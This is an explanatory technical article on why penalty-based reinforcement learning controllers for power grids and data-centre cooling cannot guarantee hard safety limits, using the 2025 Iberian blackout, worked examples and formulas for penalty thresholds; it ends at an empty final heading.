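# Hard safety constraints in model-free reinforcement learning for physical infrastructure

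## What does a learning controller do in a power grid or cooling plant, and which limits must it keep?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control something by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers have proposed using the method to control physical infrastructure, such as batteries that steady the electricity grid, electric car chargers, and data centre cooling plants.

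A learning controller in a power grid or cooling plant must stay within physical limits, because generators disconnect from a grid when its voltage climbs too high and servers wear out sooner in a hall that runs too hot. The usual method is to subtract a penalty from the controller's score whenever it breaks a limit. This discourages violations but does not rule them out, and for about a decade engineers have worked on controllers whose design makes violations impossible. How much this difference matters depends on what the controller does and what happens when it breaks a limit.

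### A battery that corrects grid frequency

European grids run at 50 hertz (cycles per second) and North American grids at 60, but the exact frequency varies with the balance between supply and demand. When customers draw more power than the turbines put in, the generators' rotors slow down and the frequency falls; when customers draw less, it rises. A battery can counteract these changes by discharging when the frequency is low and charging when it is high.

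Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, studied this task for batteries and other devices that feed the grid through inverters, the power electronics that turn direct current into alternating current. Their set-up supplies most of the field's vocabulary. The *state* is the set of quantities that describe the plant at one moment, in their case the frequency deviation and the rotor angle of every generator. The *action* is the power that the battery injects or absorbs in the next time step. A *disturbance* is an influence that the controller does not choose, such as a factory switching on or a cloud passing over a solar farm. A standard equation ties the three together for each generator $i$:

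$$M_i\dot\omega_i = -D_i\omega_i - \sum_j K_{ij}(\delta_i-\delta_j) + \sum_k b_{ik}u_k - \sum_l e_{il}d_l$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the frequency deviation, $\delta_i$ the rotor angle, $u_k$ the power from battery $k$ and $d_l$ a disturbance. The first term on the right is the generator's own damping, and the second is the pull of its neighbours through the lines. $M_i$ is the inertia. The heavier the rotor, the more slowly a given imbalance changes the frequency. $b_{ik}$ and $e_{il}$ measure how strongly battery $k$ and disturbance $l$ act on generator $i$.

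The *reward* is the score for one step. Tabas and Zhang use a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. One cost they suggest is $x^\top Qx + c\lVert u\rVert_1$. The first term grows with the square of the deviations in the state $x$, and the second grows in proportion to the power the battery uses. A controller that minimises the sum will leave a small deviation uncorrected when correcting it would take a lot of power.

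The *policy* is the rule that turns the state into an action. The devices now in service use a linear rule: half the deviation, half the response. A learned policy is usually a neural network, a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, and training means searching for parameters that make the long-run reward high. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, write the target of that search as

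$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and landing in $s_{t+1}$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$ and one step a second, a reward 100 seconds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything random, including the starting state and the disturbances.

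*Training* begins with random parameters. The network controls a simulated grid, and the algorithm uses the recorded states, actions and costs to estimate which small change to each parameter would lower the average cost. It makes those changes and repeats the cycle many times. *Test time* is the period after training, when the policy is in use and may meet conditions it never trained on.

A cooling plant fits the same description. The state is a set of temperatures inside and outside the server hall, and the actions are fan speeds and set-points for the chilled water. The disturbances are the weather and the servers' workload, and the reward is the negative of the electricity bill.

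### Why engineers leave out the model

A *model-free* method learns its policy only from the transitions and rewards it experiences. It never estimates how the plant responds to an action, and it does not use the equation above even when that equation is known. The conventional alternative, which Su and colleagues call model-based analytical optimisation, starts from such equations and solves for the best action, often at every step.

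Power grids are becoming harder to model accurately and to optimise. Su and colleagues cite new inverter-based devices, fast-changing wind and solar output, and the computation needed to optimise a large grid. Some problems, such as predicting rivals' bids in an electricity market, have no explicit model. A trained neural network also produces its output quickly because most of the computation is done during training.

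Tabas and Zhang add a reason specific to batteries. A conventional generator can respond to frequency only in a roughly linear way, whereas a battery's inverter can produce almost any response within its power rating. Inverters still mostly use linear responses because nonlinear control laws are hard to design by hand. In simulations of a small nine-bus test grid (a bus is a node where lines, generators and loads meet), their learned nonlinear policy cost less to run than robust linear controllers with the same safety guarantee. The guarantee came from a model of the grid that they used alongside the learner.

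The term "model-free" can mislead because it describes the learning algorithm, not the source of its experience. Su and colleagues report that training on real equipment is rare and mostly confined to low-risk settings such as building energy management. For power grids, researchers train almost entirely in simulators, which they build either from physical equations or from neural networks fitted to data. So there usually is a model, but the learner can access it only by trying actions, and the policy can pick up the simulator's errors without anyone noticing.

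### The limits and their figures

The grid figures below come from the European Union's 2017 guideline on operating transmission systems, published on EUR-Lex. The data-centre figures come from a letter to the European Commission by ASHRAE (2025), the engineering society whose thermal guidelines the industry uses. Grid engineers state voltage "per unit", as a multiple of a base value, so 1.05 per unit on a 400-kilovolt base is 420 kilovolts.

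| Quantity | Ordinary range | Outer limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, continental Europe | within 0.05 Hz of 50 Hz | 0.2 Hz once the frequency has settled after an imbalance; 0.8 Hz at any instant | EUR-Lex |
| Voltage at 300–400 kV, continental Europe | 0.90 to 1.05 per unit | up to 1.0875 per unit in Spain, under a special clause | EUR-Lex |
| Current in a line | the operator's thermal rating for that line | the operator's allowance for temporary overload | EUR-Lex |
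| Temperature in a data centre | up to 27 °C recommended | depends on the class of equipment | ASHRAE |

These limits vary in strictness. Grid operators may let the frequency leave the ordinary 0.05 Hz band for up to 15,000 minutes a year, nearly 3% of the time. If the deviation reaches 0.2 Hz, the generators and batteries that hold frequency reserves must deliver them in full within 30 seconds. Beyond 0.8 Hz, emergency measures begin. A battery policy of the kind Tabas and Zhang describe would operate between the 0.05 and 0.8 Hz limits, and they give 0.1 Hz as the band in which operators generally keep the frequency.

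No single limit on line loading applies everywhere. Current heats a conductor, and how much it can carry depends on the conductor and on how long the overload lasts. Each operator therefore sets a separate limit for each grid element.

The data-centre temperature limit is the least strict of the four. According to ASHRAE's letter, Facebook and Microsoft exceed the recommendation on purpose, Facebook at 29.4 °C and Microsoft with a set-point of 35 °C at its Dublin site. ASHRAE (2015) distinguishes the recommended range, which manufacturers advise for reliability and low power use, from a wider allowable range in which the equipment is designed to function. Occasional short excursions into the allowable range are generally acceptable, but long exposure can shorten the equipment's life (ASHRAE, 2017). An operator can reasonably run a data centre a degree warmer to save on electricity, but grid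 operators don't relax the 0.8 Hz frequency limit to save money.

Some limits apply to the controller's actions, and others apply to the state of the plant. A battery cannot deliver more than its rated power, and a programmer can enforce that limit on actions by clipping the network's output. Grid frequency is a state, and its value one step later depends on the action, the rest of the grid and the disturbance together. Su and colleagues identify keeping the state within its limits as the main difficulty in the field, since it is harder than limiting the controller's actions.

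### How one crossed limit becomes a blackout

Much of the equipment on a grid has a protective relay, a device that measures voltage, current or frequency and opens a circuit breaker when the reading stays past a threshold for a set time. The delay prevents brief spikes from causing a disconnection. Disconnecting the equipment protects it from damage, but also removes its contribution when the grid may already be under stress. If that loss pushes another reading past its threshold for long enough, another relay disconnects more equipment, in a sequence engineers call a cascade.

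In a classic cascading blackout, one power line trips and its current shifts to neighbouring lines, which overload and trip too. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) gives the Italian blackout of 2003 and the European disturbance of 2006 as examples, and contrasts them with the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, when 55 million people lost power and the grid lost over 30 gigawatts. The 2025 cascade spread through changes in voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the media briefing with which the association of European grid operators presented its investigation, describes it as the first blackout of its kind in Europe.

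Reactive power is the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering energy. Absorbing it lowers the local voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants operated at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in constant proportion to the ordinary power they produced, regardless of the voltage.

In the half hour before the collapse, operators damped two episodes of oscillation, partly by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but these measures also raised voltages. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes what followed, based on the final report. From 12:32, about 500 megawatts of large renewable plants reduced their output and absorbed proportionally less reactive power, so voltages rose. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage protection, disconnecting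 355 megawatts. Nineteen seconds later 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz, and within another two seconds 928 megawatts were lost across several provinces. Each plant that disconnected had been holding the voltage down, so each loss raised the voltage for the remaining plants. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe, and at 12:33:24 the last link to France disconnected.

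The defence plans worked as designed but did not help, because they were designed mainly for falling frequency. The remedy for that is to disconnect customers, which does not lower a voltage that is already too high. Shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, could have helped, but operators switched them by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Spanish rules also left hardly any margin, because they let the 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kilovolts and required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age.

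Power Magazine reports that investigators found some plants had overvoltage protection set below the limits in the rules, and that some disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. A controller that kept voltage within the grid's official limit could still have triggered their protection.

Neither ENTSO-E's briefing nor Power Magazine's account of the full report lists a learning controller among the causes of the blackout. One may have been running somewhere on the peninsula, but the published explanation doesn't require it. The automatic behaviour that made things worse came from a fixed ratio between two kinds of power and from relays with badly chosen settings, both much simpler than a neural network. The blackout therefore provides no direct evidence about reinforcement learning, but it does show how quickly a grid can fail. The grid collapsed 27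 seconds after the first large trip, too soon for a person to step in and correct a controller.

One contributing factor ENTSO-E found was that quick output changes at plants with a fixed power factor caused quick voltage changes, sometimes about as large as those from switching a piece of grid equipment. A battery policy trained to earn money from price changes could cause similar swings if it also had a fixed power factor and no limit on how fast it ramps, because its reward would encourage fast changes in output.

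### Hard and soft, at every instant and on average

A *hard constraint* is a limit that must hold at every step, under every disturbance the design allows for. Those disturbances must be bounded, because no controller can hold a frequency against a disturbance of unlimited size. Tabas and Zhang, for instance, assume that load and uncontrolled renewables can vary in any way within a fixed range, which they estimate cautiously from the capacity of that equipment. A *soft constraint* is a limit that the controller may violate but is penalized for violating.

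Su and colleagues sort constraints along a second line as well, by the stretch of time over which they apply. Write $h_t$ for the amount by which the plant exceeds a limit at step $t$, with $h_t=0$ when it is inside. An instantaneous constraint requires

$$h_t \le 0 \quad\text{for every } t.$$

A cumulative constraint caps the expected discounted total, and a close relative caps the mean over a run of $T$ steps:

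$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t h_t\right]\le\varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} h_t\right]\le\varepsilon.$$

Both are forms of *expected-cost constraint*, a cap on the average amount of violation over many runs. A probabilistic constraint asks that the total stay under the cap with at least a stated probability $\zeta$:

$$\mathbb{P}\left[\sum_t h_t\le\varepsilon\right]\ge\zeta.$$

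The choice of constraint makes a large practical difference. Suppose the limit is a deviation of 0.8 Hz, and once a day the frequency strays by 1 Hz for one second. This violates an instantaneous constraint, but the mean violation over the day is 0.2 divided by 86,400, or about two millionths of a hertz, which would pass under almost any cap above zero. A probabilistic constraint with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\zeta=0.999$ for each day would forbid this daily event but accept one bad day in a thousand, or roughly one every three years. That may be acceptable for a server hall, but it would be hard to justify for a national grid.

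Real rules combine cumulative and instantaneous constraints. The allowance of 15,000 minutes a year outside the 0.05 Hz band is a cap on an average, while the 0.8 Hz limit applies at each instant. Su and colleagues class most power-system constraints as instantaneous, but accept cumulative ones for planning, storage and load scheduling, where a brief local deviation does no harm if the long-run average is acceptable. They add that operators may allow certain voltage and line limits to be exceeded temporarily.

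A limit that allows temporary overvoltage must specify how long "temporary" is, as the 2025 Iberian blackout shows. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a legal blog post that reproduces a passage of the final report, notes that voltage in Spain stayed above 1.1 per unit for 16 seconds. The scale operators use to classify incidents counts an overvoltage only after 30 seconds, so Spain had no overvoltage violation on that scale, even though an overvoltage cascade caused the blackout. A learning controller should therefore be designed around the relays, some of which acted with no delay, rather than the 30-second criterion.

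Su and colleagues classify the power balance at each bus, equipment limits, storage capacity, certain voltages and some stability requirements as typically hard constraints. They regard other limits as soft by nature, because the aim is to stay close to a standard value and no particular point marks a sudden increase in harm. Their examples are electric car drivers' satisfaction with charging and the voltage at certain nodes. A driver who requested an 80% charge, for instance, would be only slightly inconvenienced by 78%. ASHRAE's 27 °C limit also seems to be soft.

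Su and colleagues' classification can confuse readers because it also depends on the method the engineer picks. They describe a voltage controller that measures violation as the amount by which each bus strays more than 0.05 per unit from its nominal voltage. They class this constraint as soft because the training method cannot guarantee that the total violation stays at zero. But the relay on that bus opens at the same voltage whichever algorithm the engineer used. It seems better to classify a limit as hard or soft based on the plant alone, and then to ask separately whether a method can keep it. According to Su and colleagues, penalties can encourage a controller to respect a limit but cannot guarantee that it will.

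## Why can a controller trained with penalties still break a limit?

A controller trained with penalties can still break a limit because a penalised score lets it accept violations in exchange for enough reward. Training also exposes it to only some of the disturbances it may meet later, and a good score on those does not bound what its neural network does in the states between them. The size of the penalty is hard to choose too, because a small one has no effect and a large one can destabilise training. Training with penalties therefore doesn't guarantee that a controller will keep its limits, although it may do so for years.

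### The score puts a price on violations

Let $R_t$ be the reward at step $t$ and $h_t$, as before, the amount by which the plant exceeds its limit. A penalty with weight $\lambda$ changes the target of training to

$$J_\lambda(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,(R_t-\lambda h_t)\right]=J(\pi)-\lambda\,C(\pi)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the original long-run reward and $C(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of the violations. Policy $A$ then scores higher than policy $B$ whenever

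$$J(A)-J(B)>\lambda\,[\,C(A)-C(B)\,].$$

If $A$ violates the limit more often, it still scores higher when its extra reward is more than $\lambda$ times its extra violation. This is algebra, so it holds for every plant and learning algorithm. *Learning the Optimal Power Flow* (2024), which applies reinforcement learning to running a grid at the lowest cost within its limits, notes that if the penalties are too low and the best value of the objective lies outside the limits, the learner may violate them slightly to get closer to that value. Engineers should expect the best value to lie outside the limits, since a limit only needs a penalty if crossing it would otherwise increase the reward.

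In an invented example, running a cooling plant close to its temperature limit saves 1 unit of money an hour, but each such hour carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that something, perhaps a chiller fault on a hot afternoon, pushes the server hall over the limit. The engineer sets a penalty of 1,000 per violation. On average the penalty costs 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 units an hour, so running close to the limit still earns 0.9 units an hour more than keeping well away from it. A learner that knew these odds perfectly would run close, and over a year of 8,760 hours the chance of at least one violation would be about 58%. Keeping well away scores higher only if the penalty is above 10,000.

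The policy is the best one for the score that the engineer wrote, so the violation is not a learning failure. If a violation really does 1,000 units of damage to the servers, the policy is also the best one for the plant's owner, and a soft limit is meant to allow that kind of trade. The policy is wrong for a hard limit, such as a voltage at which relays start to disconnect power plants.

The shape of the penalty also matters. Engineers may charge a flat amount for each violation or an amount proportional to its size. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) uses the square of the excess, which gives a smooth function. Suppose that each degree above the limit saves $c$ units and that an excess of $x$ degrees costs $\mu x^2$. The net gain $cx-\mu x^2$ is greatest at

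$$x=\frac{c}{2\mu},$$

which is above zero for every finite $\mu$. A larger weight brings the best operating point closer to the limit but never quite inside it, because a squared penalty is almost flat where the excess is small. The paper therefore combines the penalty with tightened limits, so that the policy aims for a point some distance inside the real ones. A flat or proportional penalty doesn't have this defect, and there are proofs that a finite weight can then be enough under certain conditions.

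*Learning the Optimal Power Flow* also considers a reward that counts the objective only when the state is inside the limits, so the controller can't gain reward by violating them. This should work where the action alone determines whether the plant stays inside the limits. In the cooling plant, chance also plays a part. A violation would forfeit one hour's reward, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of that lowers the average reward only slightly.

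### Training covers only some disturbances

If the cooling plant's penalty is raised to 20,000, twice the break-even figure, keeping away from the limit becomes the better policy. But a learner that spends 2,000 hours of training close to the limit has a $0.9999^{2000}$, or about 82%, chance of seeing no violation. In that case it receives a steady saving of 1 unit an hour and no penalties, just as it would if the penalty were 20 billion, so the size of the penalty has no effect on what it learns.

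In the other 18% of cases, at least one violation occurs in the 2,000 hours of training, and the estimated rate is at least five times the true rate. Training of this length therefore always produces an estimate that is either zero or much too high.

A simulator makes long training practical. Ten million simulated hours would contain about a thousand violations, provided the simulator includes whatever causes them. If it doesn't model chiller faults, more hours won't produce the violations those faults cause.

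Tabas and Zhang's experiment on frequency control illustrates how much a training run covers. They trained for 200 episodes of 100 steps each, with each step lasting 0.05 seconds, so training covered about 17 minutes of simulated grid time. At every step, each of the three loads moved part of the way towards a new random value from its permitted range. All three loads would reach the top of their ranges and stay there only if the simulator drew high values for all of them many times in a row. If the draws are independent, the chance that all three fall in the top tenth of their ranges is 1 in 1,000 at any step. The chance that this happens for ten steps in a row, or half a second of grid time, is 1 in $10^{30}$.

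A hard constraint has to hold even under that sequence, which may be more likely than calculated because loads on a real grid are not independent. A single cause, such as a change in price or weather, can move many of them in the same direction.

Disturbances vary continuously and training is finite, so training must leave out almost all possible disturbance sequences. Whether the omitted sequences are dangerous is an empirical question that depends on the plant and the simulator.

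### A good score does not bound the network between samples

Gaps in the training data would matter less if good behaviour at the sampled points guaranteed good behaviour between them. For some controllers it does. In Tabas and Zhang's model the next state is a linear function of the present state, the action and the disturbance:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Ed_t.$$

If the controller is also linear, with $u_t=Kx_t$, then the next state is a linear function of $x_t$ and $d_t$ alone. Six state variables and three loads, each confined to its own range, form a box with $2^9=512$ corners. A linear function over a box takes its largest and smallest values at the corners, so if the next state is within its limits at all 512, it is within them at every point in the box.

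A neural network lacks this property. In a common design, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger. Such a network divides the space of states into regions and applies a different linear rule in each (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024, *POLICEd RL*). Checking the corners of the whole box leaves the rules in its interior unchecked, and there may be very many of them.

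A controller can earn a good training score and still break a limit. The network that Tabas and Zhang trained with a penalty had two hidden layers of 256 units, or about 68,000 adjustable parameters, and was trained for 20,000 steps. Many settings of those parameters could fit that experience equally well but give different actions in states that the training never reached. Tabas and Zhang conclude that the network's nonlinearity makes it difficult to derive guarantees from the cost alone. Their penalised controller met its limits by the end of training but broke them in a later test. The score is also an average, so it can be high even if the policy does badly in a small region of states.

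A score at finitely many points cannot by itself bound a flexible function elsewhere. How badly a trained network behaves between those points is an empirical question, and many vary smoothly enough to be useful. An engineer could get a bound from extra information, such as a proven cap on how fast the network's output changes with its input (a Lipschitz constant). Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, caution that a neural network may not have a reasonably small Lipschitz constant. If the constant is large, the action could change so much between neighbouring samples that the bound is of little use.

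A controller trained with penalties can still break a limit because training misses some disturbances and the network's behaviour in those gaps is unbounded. Resolving either problem would weaken this argument considerably. Training that covered every case would leave no gaps, and a tight bound on the network's behaviour in the gaps might make a moderate number of samples enough.

### The weight is hard to choose

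The break-even penalty in the cooling plant is the hourly saving divided by the hourly probability of a violation. To set the penalty above that figure, an engineer has to know the probability. If it is 1 in 100,000, the break-even penalty is 100,000, and a penalty of 20,000 is too low by a factor of five. But engineers often choose model-free learning because they lack a good model of the plant, and without one they will struggle to estimate such a small probability. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) similarly criticizes an existing proof that requires the penalty weight to exceed a threshold but gives no usable range for the weight.

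Choosing a very large penalty, the obvious response, can disrupt training, as Yoo, Zavala and Lee (2020) explain in *A Dynamic Penalty Function Approach for Constraint-Handling in Reinforcement Learning*. Many algorithms train a second network to estimate the long-run reward from each state, and they use its estimates to improve the policy. A large penalty creates a sharp jump in the function that this network has to learn. In a simple test, Yoo and colleagues trained a network on a curve that varies by less than 1 between the limits of −5 and 5 and jumps by 50 outside them. The network fitted the curve poorly at the edges, which also distorted its estimates inside the limits. A learner that relies on such estimates may change its policy in the wrong direction.

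They then trained controllers for a simulated vehicle with limits on its position and speed, using 100 random seeds for each type of penalty. For each type, the table shows how many of the 100 controllers stayed within the limits and how many also achieved an acceptably low cost.

| Penalty | Kept the limits | Kept the limits at low cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, 20 per violation | 82 | 42 |
| Proportional, weight 20 | 62 | 48 |
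| Proportional, weight raised from 0.05 to 20 during training | 93 | 83 |

Raising the penalty weight gradually helped a great deal, because the network could learn a less steep version of the function before the steep one. But 7 of the 100 controllers trained this way still broke the limits, even though the problem had only two state variables and no random disturbances after the start.

*Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) reports tests of different penalty weights on simulated robots. Weights of 0.1 or less often led to higher rewards and more violation, while weights of 1, 10 and 100 usually led to less violation and lower rewards. No weight reliably produced a policy that met the constraint. In one task with a running robot, violations fell quickly early in training, then rose again between 100,000 and 500,000 steps as the reward increased. *Constrained Reinforcement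 Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* describes the same trade-off, in which a large weight makes the policy too cautious and a small one leaves it close to a policy trained without constraints.

Algebra proves only part of this step, that a penalty weight below break-even fails to deter violations. The problems with large weights have been observed in particular networks and algorithms, and better training methods can reduce them, as Yoo and colleagues showed. Of the four steps, this one seems the most likely to weaken as methods improve.

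### Learning from penalties requires violations

A learner that starts without knowledge of the plant has no way to tell where the limits are until it receives a penalty. A widely used update rule, Q-learning, shows why. The learner keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

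Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. The penalty affects the update only through $r$, and only in steps where a violation occurs.

A controller rarely learns to stay within a limit after violating it only once. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a penalty of 1,000, the first violation lowers the estimate for the last action by about 100. In a cooling plant, the decision that caused the violation may have come several steps earlier, because water and air take time to warm up. The estimate for that earlier decision doesn't change until the learner passes through the same states again, and then it receives only a fraction of the correction. Dalal and colleagues note that, with penalties in general, the learner has to violate the constraints often enough for the bad outcome to spread back through its estimates.

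Because violations occur by chance, the learner needs many of them to estimate their rate accurately. For the cooling plant, an estimate to within about 10% would require around a hundred violations. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation each hour, that means running close to the limit for a million hours, or 114 years. Many algorithms store past steps and train on them repeatedly, which gets more out of each violation but doesn't provide information about violations that never happened.

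Violations during training can damage real equipment. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a learner has to explore to find out what its actions do, and may choose harmful ones while it is uncertain. Training in a simulator avoids this damage, but the policy learns only the simulated causes of violations, which may differ from the real ones.

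Engineers can also penalise the controller for entering a warning zone near a limit. The controller can then learn to stay back without crossing the limit itself, although it has to enter the zone to discover it. Dalal and colleagues tested six zone widths in simulated tasks where a ball or a spaceship had to avoid the walls. The best width differed between tasks with no clear pattern, and violations continued at every width. A warning zone also gives no protection against a rare disturbance that was absent from training and carries the plant across the zone in one step.

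For data centres, Dalal and colleagues describe a related precaution. The operator sets a temperature cap below the real limit, and a conservative backup controller takes over whenever the hall reaches that cap. The learner can then break the cap repeatedly without endangering the servers. The backup controller protects the servers, and the penalty only reduces how often it takes over.

As a policy gets better at avoiding violations, it collects fewer new examples of them. Bouvier and colleagues note that this is a problem for methods that train a network to recognise unsafe states, because the network's training signal becomes sparse as violations approach zero.

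### Potential-based shaping cannot make an unsafe optimum safe

Papers on safe learning often call penalties "reward shaping". The term also refers to a technique with nearly the opposite purpose, which speeds up learning without changing the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out its theory in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

Their starting point was that extra rewards can have unintended effects. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on their paper, gives the example of a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Each move costs 1 point and the goal is worth 100. To help the learner, the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back costs 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and it can do better by repeating this forever than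 by reaching the goal. Similarly, in a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle rewarded for driving towards its goal, but not punished for driving away, went round in circles near its starting point.

The remedy is to assign each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add only the difference between the potentials of successive states:

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each move forward and there is no discounting, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back loses 4. Going forward and back now loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

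To see why this works in general, add up the extra rewards over a run of $T$ steps. Each potential appears twice with opposite signs, and all but the first and last cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the problem, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best.

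Suppose the cooling plant's engineer uses potential-based shaping and gives every state above the temperature limit a potential of −1,000, with zero everywhere else. When the hall crosses the limit, the learner loses $1{,}000\gamma$. When the hall cools down again one step later, the learner gains 1,000, which is worth $1{,}000\gamma$ after discounting, so the two cancel. Running close to the limit still saves 1 unit an hour and remains the best policy. Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal, so it can't make an unsafe optimum safe.

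Potential-based reward shaping can affect training even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof that a fixed potential $\Phi$ has the same effect as adding $\Phi$ to the learner's initial estimates. A well-chosen potential could therefore steer early exploration away from a limit and reduce violations during training. A learner that stops before finding the best policy may also end up with a different policy because of the shaping. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful applications in robotics have used simpler shaping rewards, which are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

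The cancellation can also fail if a training run ends early. Müller and Kudenko explain that the potential must be zero in any state where a run ends, even if a time limit ended it, because no later step can cancel a nonzero potential. Many simulations stop as soon as the controller breaks a limit. If the engineer leaves the potential at −1,000 in that final state, the learner never gets the 1,000 back. The shaping then acts as an ordinary penalty, which in the cooling plant would be too small to deter the violation.

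## Would a large enough penalty solve the problem?

In theory, a large enough penalty can solve the problem. For plants without random disturbances, there is a proof that the optimal policy is safe under any penalty above some finite threshold. But a trained network only approximates the optimal policy, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the network is safe. The proof also requires conditions that a grid or cooling plant may not meet.

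### A finite penalty can make the best policy safe

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) calls a plant's state viable if some policy can avoid failure forever from there, and unviable if every policy eventually leads to failure, even if the plant has not failed yet. For example, a server hall whose chillers have all broken down is already unviable while it is still cool.

Their proof has three main conditions. The plant must be deterministic, meaning the state and action determine the next state. Rewards must be bounded. The time to failure must also have an upper limit, so that no policy can delay failure indefinitely once the plant has left the viable states.

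If a policy takes an action that leads out of the viable states, it will incur the penalty $p$ within a known number of steps, so discounting leaves at least a fixed fraction of $p$. Before then, the policy can collect only a limited number of bounded rewards. Raising $p$ therefore lowers the value of leaving without limit. The value of staying viable doesn't depend on $p$ and has a fixed lower bound, however poor the rewards are. So when $p$ is above some threshold, leaving is the worse choice in every viable state, and the best policy never leaves.

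Once the penalty $p$ is above the threshold, the best policy is the safe policy that earns the most reward. Raising $p$ further doesn't change which policy that is, because a safe policy never fails and so never incurs the penalty.

The condition on the time to failure rules out some ordinary models. Suppose a quantity grows by 10% a step, the controller can subtract at most 1 per step, and the plant fails at 11. The controller can hold any value up to 10. The plant fails after 73 steps if the quantity starts at 10.001 and after 145 if it starts at 10.000001. Starting even closer to 10 delays failure further, so the time to failure has no upper limit. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that many smooth continuous-time models have this property, but argue that such models are unrealistic near the point of no return. For instance, one standard model of walking implies that some unavoidable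 falls take infinitely many steps.

### How large the penalty has to be

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a simple formula for the threshold, also for deterministic plants. Rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. After the plant breaks a limit, the learner receives $-C$ at every step. $H$ is the largest possible number of steps between the last recoverable state and the violation.

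A policy that gives up its last chance of recovery earns at most $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then pays $C$ forever:

$$\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\max}\;-\;\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,C.$$

A policy that stays recoverable earns at least $r_{\min}$ at every step, which adds up to $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe policy is better whenever the first total is below the second, and rearranging gives

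$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H}-r_{\max}.$$

The paper's formal assumption counts $H$ from the first irrecoverable state, one step later than its proof does. A reader who takes $H$ from that assumption should therefore use $H+1$ in the formula. At $H=10$ and $\gamma=0.99$, with rewards from 0 to 1, this correction raises the threshold slightly, from 0.106 to 0.117.

The table gives the threshold for rewards between 0 and 1. Its last column converts the endless per-step penalty into a single penalty with the same discounted value at the moment of violation, $C/(1-\gamma)$.

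| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Steps to violation $H$ | $C$ must exceed | Equivalent single payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 151 | 15,120 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 0.65 | 649 |

With the 0.05-second steps that Tabas and Zhang used for frequency control, 10 steps last half a second and 500 last 25 seconds. The threshold grows exponentially with $H$ because the learner discounts later events. With $\gamma=0.99$, an event 500 steps away gets only 0.66% of its full weight. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 lowers the threshold. Engineers can also shorten the delay by penalising an earlier event. If one unviable state leads to another, Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the first.

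The threshold also depends on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the only reward was for reaching the target orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the right altitude at any speed, it could collect rewards even after failure had become unavoidable, and the penalty had to reach 111. A different reward, which subtracted reward for high speed and fuel use, needed a penalty of 136.

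### Exact and smooth penalties

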